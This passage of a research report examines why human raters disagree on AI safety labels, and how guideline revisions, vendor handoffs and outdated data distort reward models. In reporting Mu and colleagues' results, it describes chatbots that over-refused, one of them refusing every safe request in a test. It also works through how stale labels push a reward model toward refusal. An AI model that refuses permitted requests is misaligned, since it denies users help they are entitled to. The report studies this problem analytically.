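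*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a later dataset paper from Peking University, shows a kind of disagreement that may not matter much for refusals. Ji, Hong and colleagues combined more than 28 human raters with AI assistance and considered the resulting labels more consistent than those in BeaverTails. They still found that variation among the raters led to inconsistent labels, and they had trouble drawing up harm categories that did not overlap. Among their 19 categories, "Economic Crime" and "White-Collar Crime" had a correlation of 0.55. If one rater files an embezzlement request under the first and another under the second, the guideline has failed to separate the two. But both raters have called the exchange unsafe, so the model will learn the same refusal unless the behavior policy treats the two crimes differently.

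### Disagreement about refusals

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four raters. Excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed over which response was better in 39% of pairs. In 11% of all pairs, some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. The dataset's quadratic weighted kappa is 0.268. This measure penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-step disagreement on the rating scale counts sixteen times as much as a one-step disagreement.

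Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the conflicting pairs and classified the apparent causes, allowing more than one per pair. In MultiPref, 5% of the conflicts were between an answer and a refusal. In one case, a user asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refused, and the other called it a fascinating question and began to answer. Another 20% were between two responses that both refused, or at least declined to accept the user's premise, such as replies to a user who asked why Latinos are privileged.

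If the 5% holds for the whole dataset, raters split over whether to refuse in about 2% of all MultiPref pairs, and over how to refuse in about 8%. These figures come from small samples of mostly ordinary requests, and a project that deliberately collects borderline requests should expect more splits over whether to refuse. In HelpSteer2, 4% of the conflicts were between an answer and a refusal, and none were between two refusals.

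### Five sources of disagreement

Agreement figures don't show why raters disagree. From their review and interviews, Harvey and colleagues identify five sources of labeling problems. All five could affect the question from the shopkeeper who wants to know about shoplifting methods:

| Source | Definition | In the shopkeeper's case | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The rater did not follow the instructions | A tired rater sees "shoplifting" and clicks "refuse" | Retrain raters, give feedback, or remove raters |
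| Ambiguity | The instructions do not contain enough information to settle the label | The guideline bans advice on crime and doesn't mention preventing it | Improve the instructions or the label categories |
| Impossibility | The item does not contain enough information | Nothing on the screen shows whether the user owns a shop | Reprocess or remove the item |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on the rater's values, beliefs or assumptions | One rater worries more about theft, another about turning away honest users | Improve the instructions or the label categories |
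| Annotator identity | The rater does not belong to the population the project needs | The rater pastes the task into a chatbot and submits its answer | Remove raters |

Only ambiguity is plainly the guideline's fault. But Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions for both ambiguity and subjectivity, because instructions can specify whose values to apply. A guideline can also help with some impossible items by stating what to assume. Raters can't find out whether the user owns a shop, but they don't need to know if the rule is to take a stated purpose at face value. If clearer wording also prevents some errors, a developer could reduce four of the five kinds of disagreement by rewriting the guideline, even though the original guideline didn't necessarily cause all four.

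Raters can lose pay when managers misjudge the source of disagreement. Harvey and colleagues describe research on managers who treated low agreement as error, rejected the work of large numbers of raters, and declined to pay them. If 40 of 100 raters give the "wrong" answer to the same item, inattention is unlikely to explain all 40 answers. If the instructions are unclear, new raters will have the same problem.

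One inexpensive way to identify errors is to show raters some items a second time. A rater who clicked carelessly will often give a different answer, while one who acted on a firm belief will usually repeat it. Researchers rarely measure this consistency, called test-retest reliability. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers in the main computational linguistics archive, of which 56 reported it. Retesting can't distinguish a vague guideline from a difference of values, though, because someone who has settled on one reading of an unclear rule will repeat the label as consistently as someone with a strong opinion.

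### What "underspecification" means in the MultiPref study

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to raters' individual preferences, not to mistakes. Their category "task underspecification" refers to vague requests from users, not vague guidelines. For example, when a user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response describes itself as a database while the other starts acting like one. Both readings are reasonable, and raters differ over which they prefer. The category accounts for 20% of the conflicts in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2. In Harvey and colleagues' terms, this is closer to impossibility than to ambiguity, since the information is missing from the item. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the chatbot's responses, which some raters overlooked or took less seriously than others.

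The most common cause was length, which played a part in 38% of MultiPref conflicts and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a matter of taste, but it could equally be a gap in the guideline, since a developer could tell raters to prefer the shorter of two adequate answers. The researchers classified pairs of responses by how they differed, and a difference in length looks the same whether the raters had no rule about length or ignored one. Their classification therefore doesn't show how much disagreement better instructions would have prevented.

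The researchers were also somewhat inconsistent in classifying the causes of disagreement. When three of them independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

### Working out a rater's rules from the labels

Asking raters to explain every label is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Alex Oesterling of Harvard and colleagues at Apple try to recover a rater's reasoning from the labels alone. They call the result an Annotator Policy Model. It is a short set of rules that predicts which texts a given rater will call unsafe. They build it in four steps:

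1. They have a language model read through a safety dataset and list words and phrases relevant to safety. They then remove near-duplicates and group similar entries, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". From BeaverTails they obtained 483 concepts.
2. They mark each text with the concepts it contains, about ten on average. The marks record only what is present, for example a mention of a weapon, and not whether it is harmful.
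3. For each rater, they fit a simple model that predicts the rater's labels from these marks. In one version, the model is a list of alternatives, each a combination of concepts. It calls a text unsafe if any combination on the list is present, and otherwise safe.
4. They fit the same kind of model to the gold labels and look for rules that appear in the rater's model but not in the gold one.

Suppose the gold model labels a conversation unsafe if it contains both "weapon" and "model: gives instructions". A rater's model has the same rule and a second one, "user: asks about a crime". The extra rule suggests that this rater is judging the user's words, although the task is to judge the chatbot's.

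Oesterling and colleagues checked that the method can find a known difference by telling one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The fitted rules showed which copy had received which instruction. They also edited texts to remove the features that a model relied on, and found that the original grader usually changed its label as predicted. Some of the edits were poor tests because the editing model had only added a disclaimer.

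### Three patterns in DICES

Oesterling and colleagues applied the method to the human raters in DICES and found three ways some raters' labels differed from the gold labels.

Some raters marked a conversation unsafe when the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. Oesterling and colleagues call this an operational failure, meaning that the raters misunderstood the task. But the form may have misled them. Aroyo and colleagues report that the screen highlighted the chatbot's last reply as the text to assess, while the questions asked whether "the conversation" contained harmful content, bias or misinformation. A rater who answered the question as written could reasonably say yes because of the user's words. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), who compare GPT-4 with the DICES raters in *Annotation alignment*, point out that the DICES paper did not release the full guidelines.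 The unreleased parts may have resolved the contradiction. If they didn't, the guideline is at least partly at fault.

Other projects have made different choices about what to label. BeaverTails raters judged the question and answer together, on the principle that a good answer can neutralize a dangerous question. Aegis2.0 raters labeled the whole dialogue, which avoided the confusion but produced no label for the response. When most raters called a dialogue unsafe, the researchers had a panel of language models decide whether the response was also unsafe, since it might have been a refusal.

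In the second DICES pattern, raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The gold labels mark these replies as safe. Oesterling and colleagues classify this as ambiguity, because the policy is unclear about whether deflection is an adequate response, and they think the raters' view has merit. A chatbot that answers a racist remark with a question about the weather has said nothing harmful, but the user may take the reply as acceptance.

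The third pattern concerns follow-up questions. The DICES chatbot was often friendly and noncommittal, and asked users to say more about whatever they had raised. Some raters considered this unsafe because it invited further discussion of a harmful topic. The gold labels for these replies are again "safe," and the policy again doesn't specify which label is correct. Adding a sentence to the policy on each point would give future raters a rule to follow, but it wouldn't show that the raters who objected were wrong.

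### How far to trust the diagnosis

The comparison treats the gold labels as the correct reading of the policy. In DICES, a trust and safety expert at Google wrote each gold label, and a panel of five experts checked it. The experts also define the guidelines that raters follow, so their labels are good evidence of what Google intended. But if the guideline didn't mention deflection, raters had no way to learn that intention, and those who disagreed with the gold label did not misread the guideline.

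The three patterns also explain only the disagreements in which a rater says unsafe and the gold label is safe. In the models, a text is safe unless a rule makes it unsafe, so a rater's extra rules can only add "unsafe" labels. Across DICES, the experts' gold label and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of conversations. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Individual raters may well have given many extra unsafe labels that the majority outvoted. Still, most of the conflict between the experts and the crowd is about harms that the crowd did not see or did not count. Researchers could study this conflict by looking for rules that the gold model contains and a rater's model lacks, but the three patterns come from the opposite comparison.

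Another concern is that the rules fit the labels imperfectly. The researchers tested them on model graders, which are language models that apply a safety policy in place of human raters. For five graders labeling the drugs and weapons part of BeaverTails, the rules reproduced between 71% and 83% of each grader's labels. Yet any two of the graders gave conflicting labels to only 10–20% of the texts, so another grader's labels would usually predict a grader's labels at least as well as the rules fitted to it. The rules are useful for suggesting what to check, and the researchers also examined individual conversations, but a difference between two sets of rules may partly reflect a poor fit.

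The model graders' 10–20% disagreement must come from how they interpret the task, gaps in their knowledge, or the values they absorbed in training, because they don't get tired or misremember a training session. BeaverTails provides no detailed guideline with its labels, so the graders had to interpret a lot themselves. The human BeaverTails raters disagreed on about 18% of labels across all categories, which is within the graders' range, although Oesterling and colleagues expected humans to disagree more. The graders were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three small Qwen models, all well behind current systems, so newer graders may agree more often.

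The hardest problem is that a fitted rule doesn't show why a rater labels as they do. A rater who marks deflections unsafe may believe that the policy requires an explicit refusal, or may know that it doesn't and object anyway, and the fitted rule is the same in both cases. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that ambiguity is hard to separate from values, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. They give the example of a principle that AI output should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", which a developer can't make precise without deciding whose idea of equality to use.

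Outsiders can't always tell whether the DICES labels record the raters' opinions or Google's. Movva and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate the DICES conversations and looked at the 27 that it rated safe and most raters rated unsafe. In 17 of them, a user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and received an innocuous answer, such as a recommendation to communicate openly in a relationship. The raters may have disapproved of chatbots giving advice, or they may have been following an unpublished part of the guideline that required them to mark it unsafe, as Surge's guidance did for medical advice.

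### Differences between groups of raters

If disagreement came mainly from values shared by people of similar background, raters should agree much more within a demographic group than across groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested this on DICES. For each group, they calculated alpha among its members and divided it by a similar score between members and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. To see whether a ratio could be due to chance, they shuffled the raters' demographic profiles many times and recalculated it.

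White men had the highest ratio of in-group to out-group agreement, at 1.26 (0.218 with one another and 0.173 with other raters). They chose safe over unsafe by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one for raters overall. Latine women had the highest internal agreement, at 0.238. Asian women had the lowest, at 0.073, and agreed more with raters outside their group than with each other. Grouping raters by age alone or gender alone made no significant difference.

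These differences show that background affects safety labels, but it doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Even the most cohesive group had an alpha of only 0.24, barely above the figure for all raters. If a developer had hired only Latine women, the raters would still have disagreed on a large share of conversations. Movva and colleagues reached a compatible result when they measured how closely each rater's labels followed GPT-4's. They found about as much variation within many race-and-gender groups as across the whole pool.

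The rest could be the guideline's fault, but could also reflect personal values that don't follow demographic lines. Some of the differences Oesterling and colleagues found are easy to understand as judgments about risk. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education tended to call this unsafe, while those with a high school education or less tended to call it safe. Both labels are compatible with a ban on harmful medical advice that doesn't define which remedies are too trivial to count.

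### Changing the instructions and keeping the items

All of this evidence comes from labels that raters produced under one set of instructions. A more direct test is to have similar raters label the same items under different instructions and see how much the agreement changes. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) did this for hate speech.

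A labeling project can be descriptive or prescriptive. A descriptive project surveys what people believe, so it encourages raters to use their own judgment and treats disagreement as part of the result. A prescriptive project tries to get raters to apply one belief consistently, as spelled out in a guideline. If they disagree, either they misapplied the guideline or it was inadequate. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the guideline is at fault only when the project is prescriptive. Anthropic's raters in 2022 used their own intuitions about harm, so their disagreements were not failures to follow a definition. A company that wants its chatbot to follow a content policy needs prescriptive labeling. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) makes the same point about hate-speech datasets, most of which exist to train classifiers and therefore need consistent labels.

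Röttger and colleagues argue that many projects never decide whether their labels should represent a range of opinion or apply a single policy. These projects give raters a short definition that includes subjective terms, and the resulting labels do neither.

The researchers randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20. Every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two groups answered whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. The prescriptive group got detailed guidelines and was told to set personal feelings aside. The control group got only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or people for belonging to one.

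| Group | Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Pairs of raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts with the short definition and 6.3% with the detailed guidelines. The difference is 21.2 percentage points, or 77% of the disagreement under the short definition. Raters with the detailed guidelines did not disagree less simply because they called nearly everything harmless. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, would then have stayed low.

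The control group had a definition to apply, yet its raters agreed no more than people who were giving their own opinions. Raters within each of these two groups also disagreed about much the same posts. Röttger and colleagues conclude that raters with little guidance fall back on their personal views. This helps explain why ambiguity and values are so hard to separate in existing labels. When a short definition leaves a case open, raters decide it by their own values, so both can contribute to a single conflicting label. The detailed guidelines left raters fewer cases to decide by opinion, but didn't change their opinions about hateful posts.

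### Does the result apply to chatbot safety?

The 77% is not an estimate of the guideline's share of disagreement in chatbot data. Röttger and colleagues chose only posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, to provoke disagreement. A typical dataset contains many clear cases, where there is less disagreement for a guideline to remove. The study also tested only one set of detailed guidelines on 200 short posts, with raters who all lived in the United Kingdom. Only the prescriptive group was told to set feelings aside, which may explain part of its higher agreement. The study measured how consistently raters labeled the posts and did not test whether the labels were correct.

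Chatbot safety guidelines also have to deal with sources of disagreement that hate-speech guidelines don't. Raters must separate the user's words from the chatbot's, and the harm in an answer may depend on who is asking. A more detailed guideline can settle the first problem, but it can settle the second only by telling raters what to assume about the user, and some of those assumptions will be wrong. Some disagreement will also remain under any definition. *Hate Speech Criteria* notes that experts may judge the same case differently even under criminal law, where definitions are as prescriptive as they get.

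Some evidence from chatbot data suggests that the choice of rules changes the labels. *CourtGuard* (2026) compares the existing labels in PKU-SafeRLHF with the verdicts of a system that judges text against a written policy. The system used a different rubric, aligned with that of the industry consortium MLCommons. Most of the changed labels were for borderline answers that gave facts about something harmful in a neutral tone. The original labels counted these answers as safe, but under the new rubric they could count as helping someone do harm. An AI system also replaced the original human and AI labelers, and *CourtGuard* cites overlapping categories and inconsistent raters as other causes of the changes. But a neutral list of shoplifting methods is the same kind of answer, and a rater can't label it consistently without knowing whether facts that a thief could use count as help.

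## What happens when the guideline changes during a project?

Raters who follow their guideline perfectly can still produce contradictory labels when developers revise it during a project, because labels from before and after the revision end up in the same dataset. A developer may clarify a rule, reverse it, or change which of two conflicting goals takes priority, and each kind of change makes different old labels wrong.

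| Change | Example | Old labels that become wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The guideline already permitted advice on preventing crime. A new sentence confirms that this includes telling shopkeepers how thieves work. | Those from raters who had guessed the other way |
| Reversal | Raters used to prefer a refusal whenever a user asked how people commit a crime. They now prefer an answer without step-by-step detail. | Nearly all labels on the requests that the rule covers |
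| New ranking of goals | Helpfulness used to come first. Harmlessness now does. | Those on pairs in which one response is more helpful and the other more harmless |

A reversal does the most damage, but the developer can find the affected labels by date. Dates help less with a clarification. Careful raters disagreed before the clarification, so some of the old labels are right and some are wrong. A new ranking of goals leaves many comparisons unchanged, since a response that is both more helpful and less harmful than the other wins under either order.

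### Clarifications

Mu and colleagues checked a sample of their raters' labels every week for signs of gaps in the instructions, and sent out new instructions when necessary. For example, they had to keep explaining what they meant when they asked raters to collect "diverse" responses to each prompt. This clarification did not make any individual score wrong, but the responses collected earlier may have been too similar to be very useful for training the reward model.

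Another gap in the guideline was harder to repair. Some raters who ranked replies about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. Adding a sentence about location to the guideline would correct future labels but wouldn't show which old rankings depended on the phone number. The developer could search for replies that contain the number, but someone would still have to rank them again.

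During the InstructGPT project OpenAI also changed the form that contractors filled in, so not every prompt has an answer in every field. Contractors marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as "ambiguous". Ouyang and colleagues give no figure for "ambiguous" test prompts, but report that the intent was unclear in 7.9% of them. The two figures are comparable only if "intent unclear" is a new name for "ambiguous", and it may be a narrower question. When OpenAI replaced its "potentially harmful" question with narrower ones, the old answers could not be converted, because a "yes" to the broad question doesn't show which kind of harm the contractor had in mind.

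*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes regular calibration sessions for the raters who labeled data for OpenAI's moderation classifier, a model that detects hateful, violent, sexual and similar text. The researchers reviewed ambiguous cases and cases where outside raters disagreed with OpenAI's own auditors, then added definitions and examples to the instructions. After each session, some labels in the dataset predated the new wording. The researchers do not report relabeling those items in response to the changed instructions.

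### Google's rule on repeated slurs

Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a *Guardian* report by Varsha Bansal on the people who rate Google's AI products through the vendor GlobalLogic. Rachael Sawyer, a rater there since March 2024, told Bansal that the model was not allowed to use racial slurs until February 2025. Since then, she said, it has been allowed to repeat a slur the user typed but not to introduce one. The *Guardian* also saw a GlobalLogic document from April 2025 that applies the same rule to hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, violence, gore and lies. Repeating such content is not a safety violation as long as the model did not generate it.

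Google replied that its policies on hate speech had not changed. In December 2024, however, it had added a clause to its prohibited use policy that allows exceptions where "harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public", as in art or education. Bansal suggests that the clause fits the raters' new rule. Google and Sawyer could both be right, since a company can change what it tells raters without changing its policy. But an exception under the clause depends on a public benefit, while one under the raters' rule depends only on who used the slur first, which is easier to see on a screen.

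The change made violation labels wrong only on responses that repeat the user, so raters' violation labels on slurs the model had introduced were still correct. A program could find most of the affected slur labels by checking whether the slur appears in the user's message. A word list wouldn't identify lies or harassment, so people would have to reread those conversations.

The date of the change is also uncertain. Sawyer dates the new slur rule to February, but the document is from April. If raters heard about the rule before they had it in writing, some may have applied it in March while others did not. A developer who sorted labels by the document's date could then put some of them under the wrong rule. Another GlobalLogic rater told Bansal that guidelines sometimes changed too fast for raters to enforce consistently.

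Google said that raters' scores help it measure its systems but do not directly affect its models. If so, the change would distort those measurements, because raters would report fewer violations after February even if the model's responses stayed the same.

A revision can also make new labels worse than the old ones. Bansal cites a *TechCrunch* report that in December Google stopped letting contractors skip Gemini prompts outside their expertise, including those on healthcare. Contractors now had to judge the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. The later labels on medical prompts therefore include partial judgments from people who would have skipped those prompts under the old rule.

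### InstructGPT's two orders of priority

OpenAI deliberately changed its priorities during the InstructGPT project, putting helpfulness first in the training labels but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the evaluation order reflected "what we really care about", but using it in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work.

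The difference between the two orders matters most when a user asks for something harmful, because the training labels favor the response that helps and the evaluators favor the one that avoids harm. OpenAI therefore evaluated the model partly against a standard its reward model had never learned.

The same contractors produced the training data and evaluated the models, so some may have carried their old habits into the evaluation. A separate group of raters who had produced no training data ranked the models similarly, which suggests those habits did not affect the overall result. But most of the prompts were ordinary requests, so the habits could still have influenced judgments on the few sensitive ones.

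OpenAI could have kept most of the training labels if it had decided to make them match the evaluation. Helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict on the 6.9% of prompts that contractors marked as sensitive, which would be about 2,300 of the 33,207 in the reward model's training data. Conflicts between helpfulness and truthfulness would add more. The yes/no answers about violent or sexual content would all have remained valid, because a new ranking changes how much a quality counts, not whether a response has it. A developer that keeps separate scores for helpfulness and harm can recalculate many comparisons without asking a rater. Separate scores would also make it easier to adapt old data when a company reorganizes its principles, as OpenAI did with its Model Spec in October 2026.

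### A thousand comparisons under two rules

Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons between a refusal and an answer, all for requests like the shopkeeper's. Raters made 600 of them under an old rule that prefers the refusal, and 400 under a new rule that prefers the answer. They apply the rule in force correctly 95% of the time. The number of comparisons that favor the refusal is

600 × 0.95 + 400 × 0.05 = 570 + 20 = 590.

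In the pooled data, 59% of comparisons favor refusing, so the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.59 / 0.41), or about 0.36 toward refusal. The reward model therefore learns the opposite of the current rule, even though the raters made few mistakes. If the developer had trained on the new labels alone, the gap would have been ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.94 toward answering.

The calculation assumes that the reward model receives only the request and the two responses, with nothing to show which version of the guideline applied. It also assumes that the old and new comparisons cover the same kinds of request. If the old comparisons were mostly about shoplifting and the new ones mostly about lock-picking, the reward model could learn a different rule for each topic, and the chatbot might refuse the shopkeeper while answering the locksmith. Giving the reward model version tags during training would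 also break the calculation's assumptions. *CoPE* (2025) describes a related approach, in which a small labeling model trains on contradictory examples so that its labels depend on the policy text supplied with each item.

Adding new labels dilutes the old ones slowly:

| Comparisons made under the old rule | Comparisons that favor refusal | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 2.94 toward refusal |
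| 60% | 59% | 0.36 toward refusal |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 25% | 27.5% | 0.97 toward answering |
| 10% | 14% | 1.82 toward answering |
| 0% | 5% | 2.94 toward answering |

The developer would need 5,400 new comparisons to bring the 600 old ones down to 10% of the total, and the gap would still be well below 2.94.

The mixture of labels from before and after the change is also easy to mistake for ordinary disagreement. Two raters working under the same version would agree on 90.5% of comparisons (0.95² + 0.05²), but two labels drawn at random from the pool would match only about 52% of the time (0.59² + 0.41²). A developer who saw only the second figure might blame careless raters or a divisive topic. Calculating agreement month by month would reveal the rule change.

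Gold labels have to change at the same time as the guideline. If the developer forgets to update them, a rater who applies the new rule correctly 95% of the time will fail 95% of the checks on requests whose correct label has changed.

### Measured effects of outdated labels

Mu and colleagues trained a chatbot on outdated safety data, both for the responses it imitated and for its reward model, and it over-refused often. They then added a second reward, which a language model calculated from the current rules, and left the old labels in place. The chatbot became safer and its over-refusals fell by 10%. In the worked example, a rule-based reward that favored the answer by 1 point would outweigh the outdated gap of 0.36.

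The experiment doesn't show that the age of the labels caused the over-refusal. A chatbot trained on current human labels also refused too much, and the same added reward cut its over-refusals by 16%. Mu and colleagues also don't describe how the old guideline differed from the new one. Their results suggest that a small number of labels can have a large effect. Safety data made up only about 1% of the current reward model's training data, yet an imbalance in an earlier version of the safety data produced a chatbot that refused every safe request in the test.

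*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a content-moderation study, isolates the effect of a policy change more cleanly because it changes the policy while keeping the posts the same. It used 50,000 posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu that might stir up hostility between men and women. Twenty expert moderators sorted them into four levels of risk. Safety experts then simulated a policy revision by writing four exemptions, including ones for legal education and for factual discussion of one individual. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts (20%).

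Lu and colleagues measured precision, the share of posts assigned to a level that belong there, and recall, the share of posts at that level that the system finds. For a classifier fine-tuned on labeled posts, average precision fell from 77.2% to 65.1% after the revision, and average recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. They don't say whether they retrained the classifier on the revised labels, but they probably didn't. If we treat these figures as rough accuracy, a classifier that kept its old predictions would be right on 77% of the posts whose labels didn't change, or about 62% of all posts. It would also be right on a few of the changed posts that it had misjudged before, which would bring the total close to the reported 65%.

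Their own system stores labeled posts in a library. To classify a new post, it finds the 16 most similar stored posts and takes a vote among the labels of those that are similar enough. After the revision, the researchers updated the affected entries without retraining anything. Precision fell only slightly, from 84.6% to 82.9%, and recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. This supports correcting only the affected labels, at least when a system uses its stored labels directly. A reward model stores what it learned in its parameters, so a developer would have to correct the labels and then retrain it.

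### Discarding, relabeling or down-weighting

For the 1,000 comparisons, the main options compare as follows:

| What happens to the 600 old comparisons | Learned gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps them | 0.36 toward refusal | No labeling cost, but the model learns the wrong rule |
| They count half as much | 0.26 toward answering | No new labels, but a weak preference |
| They count a tenth as much | 1.60 toward answering | No new labels, but some of the old rule remains |
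| The developer discards them | 2.94 toward answering | 600 labels lost |
| Raters label them again | 2.94 toward answering | 600 new judgments |

Discarding the old data is quick, but real comparisons aren't interchangeable, so it can remove all the examples of a topic. If the old data contained the only examples about pickpocketing, the reward model has to extrapolate from other topics once they are gone. If the comparisons were interchangeable, the loss of precision would matter little, because the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.23 with 400 comparisons and 0.15 with 1,000, both small beside a gap of 2.94.

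Lu and colleagues give a rough idea of how much performance drops when coverage is lost. When they halved their library from 40,000 cases to 20,000, a combined score for precision and recall fell from 83.8% to 78.4%. This drop is smaller than the fine-tuned classifier's drop after the policy change, but the figures come from different systems. The researchers also kept the mix of labels constant when they shrank the library, whereas a developer who discards only the labels affected by a revision loses examples in the areas where the rule is new.

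Relabeling keeps that coverage, but the developer first has to find the affected items. In the Xiaohongshu dataset, only 10,000 labels changed, yet the researchers had an exemption field filled in for all 50,000 posts. The search is easy when the rule depends on something a program can detect, such as a repeated slur. Otherwise it can take more work than the relabeling. For the image classifier *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Google relabeled some images that an earlier dataset had labeled violent, sexual or illegal, because they did not violate Google's own policy.

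If the new guideline completely reverses the old one, the developer could swap the preferred and rejected responses in the 600 old comparisons. This produces 570 preferences for the answer and 30 for the refusal, the same 95% accuracy as new labels, at almost no cost. Swapping works only if the rule alone decided every comparison. If some of the old answers contained step-by-step instructions for theft, the refusal should still be preferred in those comparisons, and swapping would reward the instructions. Ideal responses that raters wrote for the chatbot to imitate are the most expensive to update, because someone has to write an answer to replace each refusal.

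Markov and colleagues use a cheaper method to find ordinary labeling mistakes. They split the training data in two, train a model on each half, and flag every label that conflicts with the prediction of the model trained on the other half. Auditors check a sample of the flagged labels, and if more than 30% are wrong, raters redo all the flagged labels. After a guideline is reversed, this method could flag correct labels and miss wrong ones. In the worked example, most labels in both halves would favor refusal, so both models would predict refusal and flag the 410 comparisons that favor the answer. All 410 are correct under the new rule, so the auditors would find no mistakes and the 590 wrong labels would stay in the data. If the developer trained the checking model only on labels made after the change, that model would predict the answer and flag those 590.

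Down-weighting makes little sense when the developer knows that a label is wrong, because even at a tenth of its weight the label still trains the model toward the wrong answer. It is more useful when nobody can tell which old labels the revision affected and most of them are probably still right. But it also weakens the correct labels. In the Xiaohongshu data, halving the weight of every old label would weaken four correct labels for each wrong one.

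Relabeling also takes time, and the developer has to decide what to do in the meantime. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020), a survey by Facebook researchers, describes the same problem in content moderation, where one policy change can require the company to retrain several classifiers. Until then, the company can delay the new policy, apply it quickly and make mistakes, or give human reviewers more of the work. A chatbot developer can rely less on human reviewers, because they can't check every reply before the user sees it.

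## Do different vendors and teams read the same policy differently?

Large developers often buy labels from several vendors. Google contracts with GlobalLogic and Accenture for ratings of its AI products, and used to contract with Appen. If two vendors teach the same policy differently, the developer gets contradictory labels, as it does after a rule change, but can't separate them by date. Leaked documents and raters' accounts show many ways this can happen. However, no public study appears to isolate a vendor's effect on safety labels, and the closest study found no statistically significant difference between two groups of raters.

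### How a policy changes on its way to the rater

A developer typically sends its policy to a project manager at the vendor, and the vendor's staff turn it into a training document. Raters then ask questions in a chat channel, and reviewers correct their work. Two vendors might therefore write separate training documents from the same sentence, such as "Refuse advice on committing crimes, but help people prevent them."

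| Step | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Project manager | Passes on the whole sentence | Shortens it to "refuse advice on crime" |
| Training document | Adds an example about a shopkeeper | Adds an example about a burglar |
| Chat channel | A rater asks about landlords, and a supervisor says to help them | Nobody asks |
| Reviewer feedback | Sends back refusals to shopkeepers | Sends back answers about shoplifting |

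Vendor B loses the exemption for prevention at the first step, so its raters can't apply it, however careful they are. Vendor A ends up with a rule about landlords that the developer never wrote and may never see.

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a field study of image labeling, describes a Bulgarian vendor whose Spanish client sent PDF instructions for marking damage in photographs of cars. The vendor's founder explained the instructions in English, and a colleague translated them into Arabic for annotators who knew little English. Only the founder could say anything about the client's planned product, and only vaguely. So when the instructions didn't cover a case, the annotators had little sense of the client's purpose to guide them. Translation probably matters more for harm labels than for car damage, because a word like "denigrate" may have no exact equivalent in the rater's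 language.

Some vendors add further layers between the client and the annotators. At the company described in *Making Data Work Count* (2023), headquarters wins projects and passes them to separate annotation centers. At least seven subcontractors employ some of GlobalLogic's raters, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers and contractors.

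A developer and a vendor can also disagree about which material a project covers. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a pilot project in which the vendor Sama was collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI, not labeling them. A billing document listed some of the images under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that its agreement had not mentioned illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering some illegal categories after work began. It also said that its own staff had not put the request through the proper channels. OpenAI said it never intended to collect images in the child sexual abuse category and called the episode a miscommunication.

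A single rater's question can go unanswered too, or the answer may not reach other teams. Perrigo saw documents in which a Sama employee asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label an explicit story as sexual violence, because it began with a rape but later made the victim's consent ambiguous. The documents contain no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. Sama had divided about three dozen workers into separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. If OpenAI had answered only the employee who asked, the violence team could have labeled similar passages differently.

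One shared chat room may be enough for a small team like InstructGPT's, but larger operations can spread guidance across more places. A worker who wrote in The Spinoff about joining an AI-training project had to join several Slack channels and read long Google Docs about rating responses. An answer in one vendor's channel does not reach another vendor's raters unless someone passes it on.

### Rules that the vendor writes

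In July 2025, *Business Insider* reported on a set of instructions that Surge AI had left open to anyone with the link. beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* reproduces part of the article. The main document was a spreadsheet of websites that Surge's workers could or could not use while fine-tuning Anthropic's Claude to sound more "helpful, honest, and harmless". They could use Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but not the *New York Times* or Reddit. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports more than 120 permitted sites and at least 50 forbidden ones.

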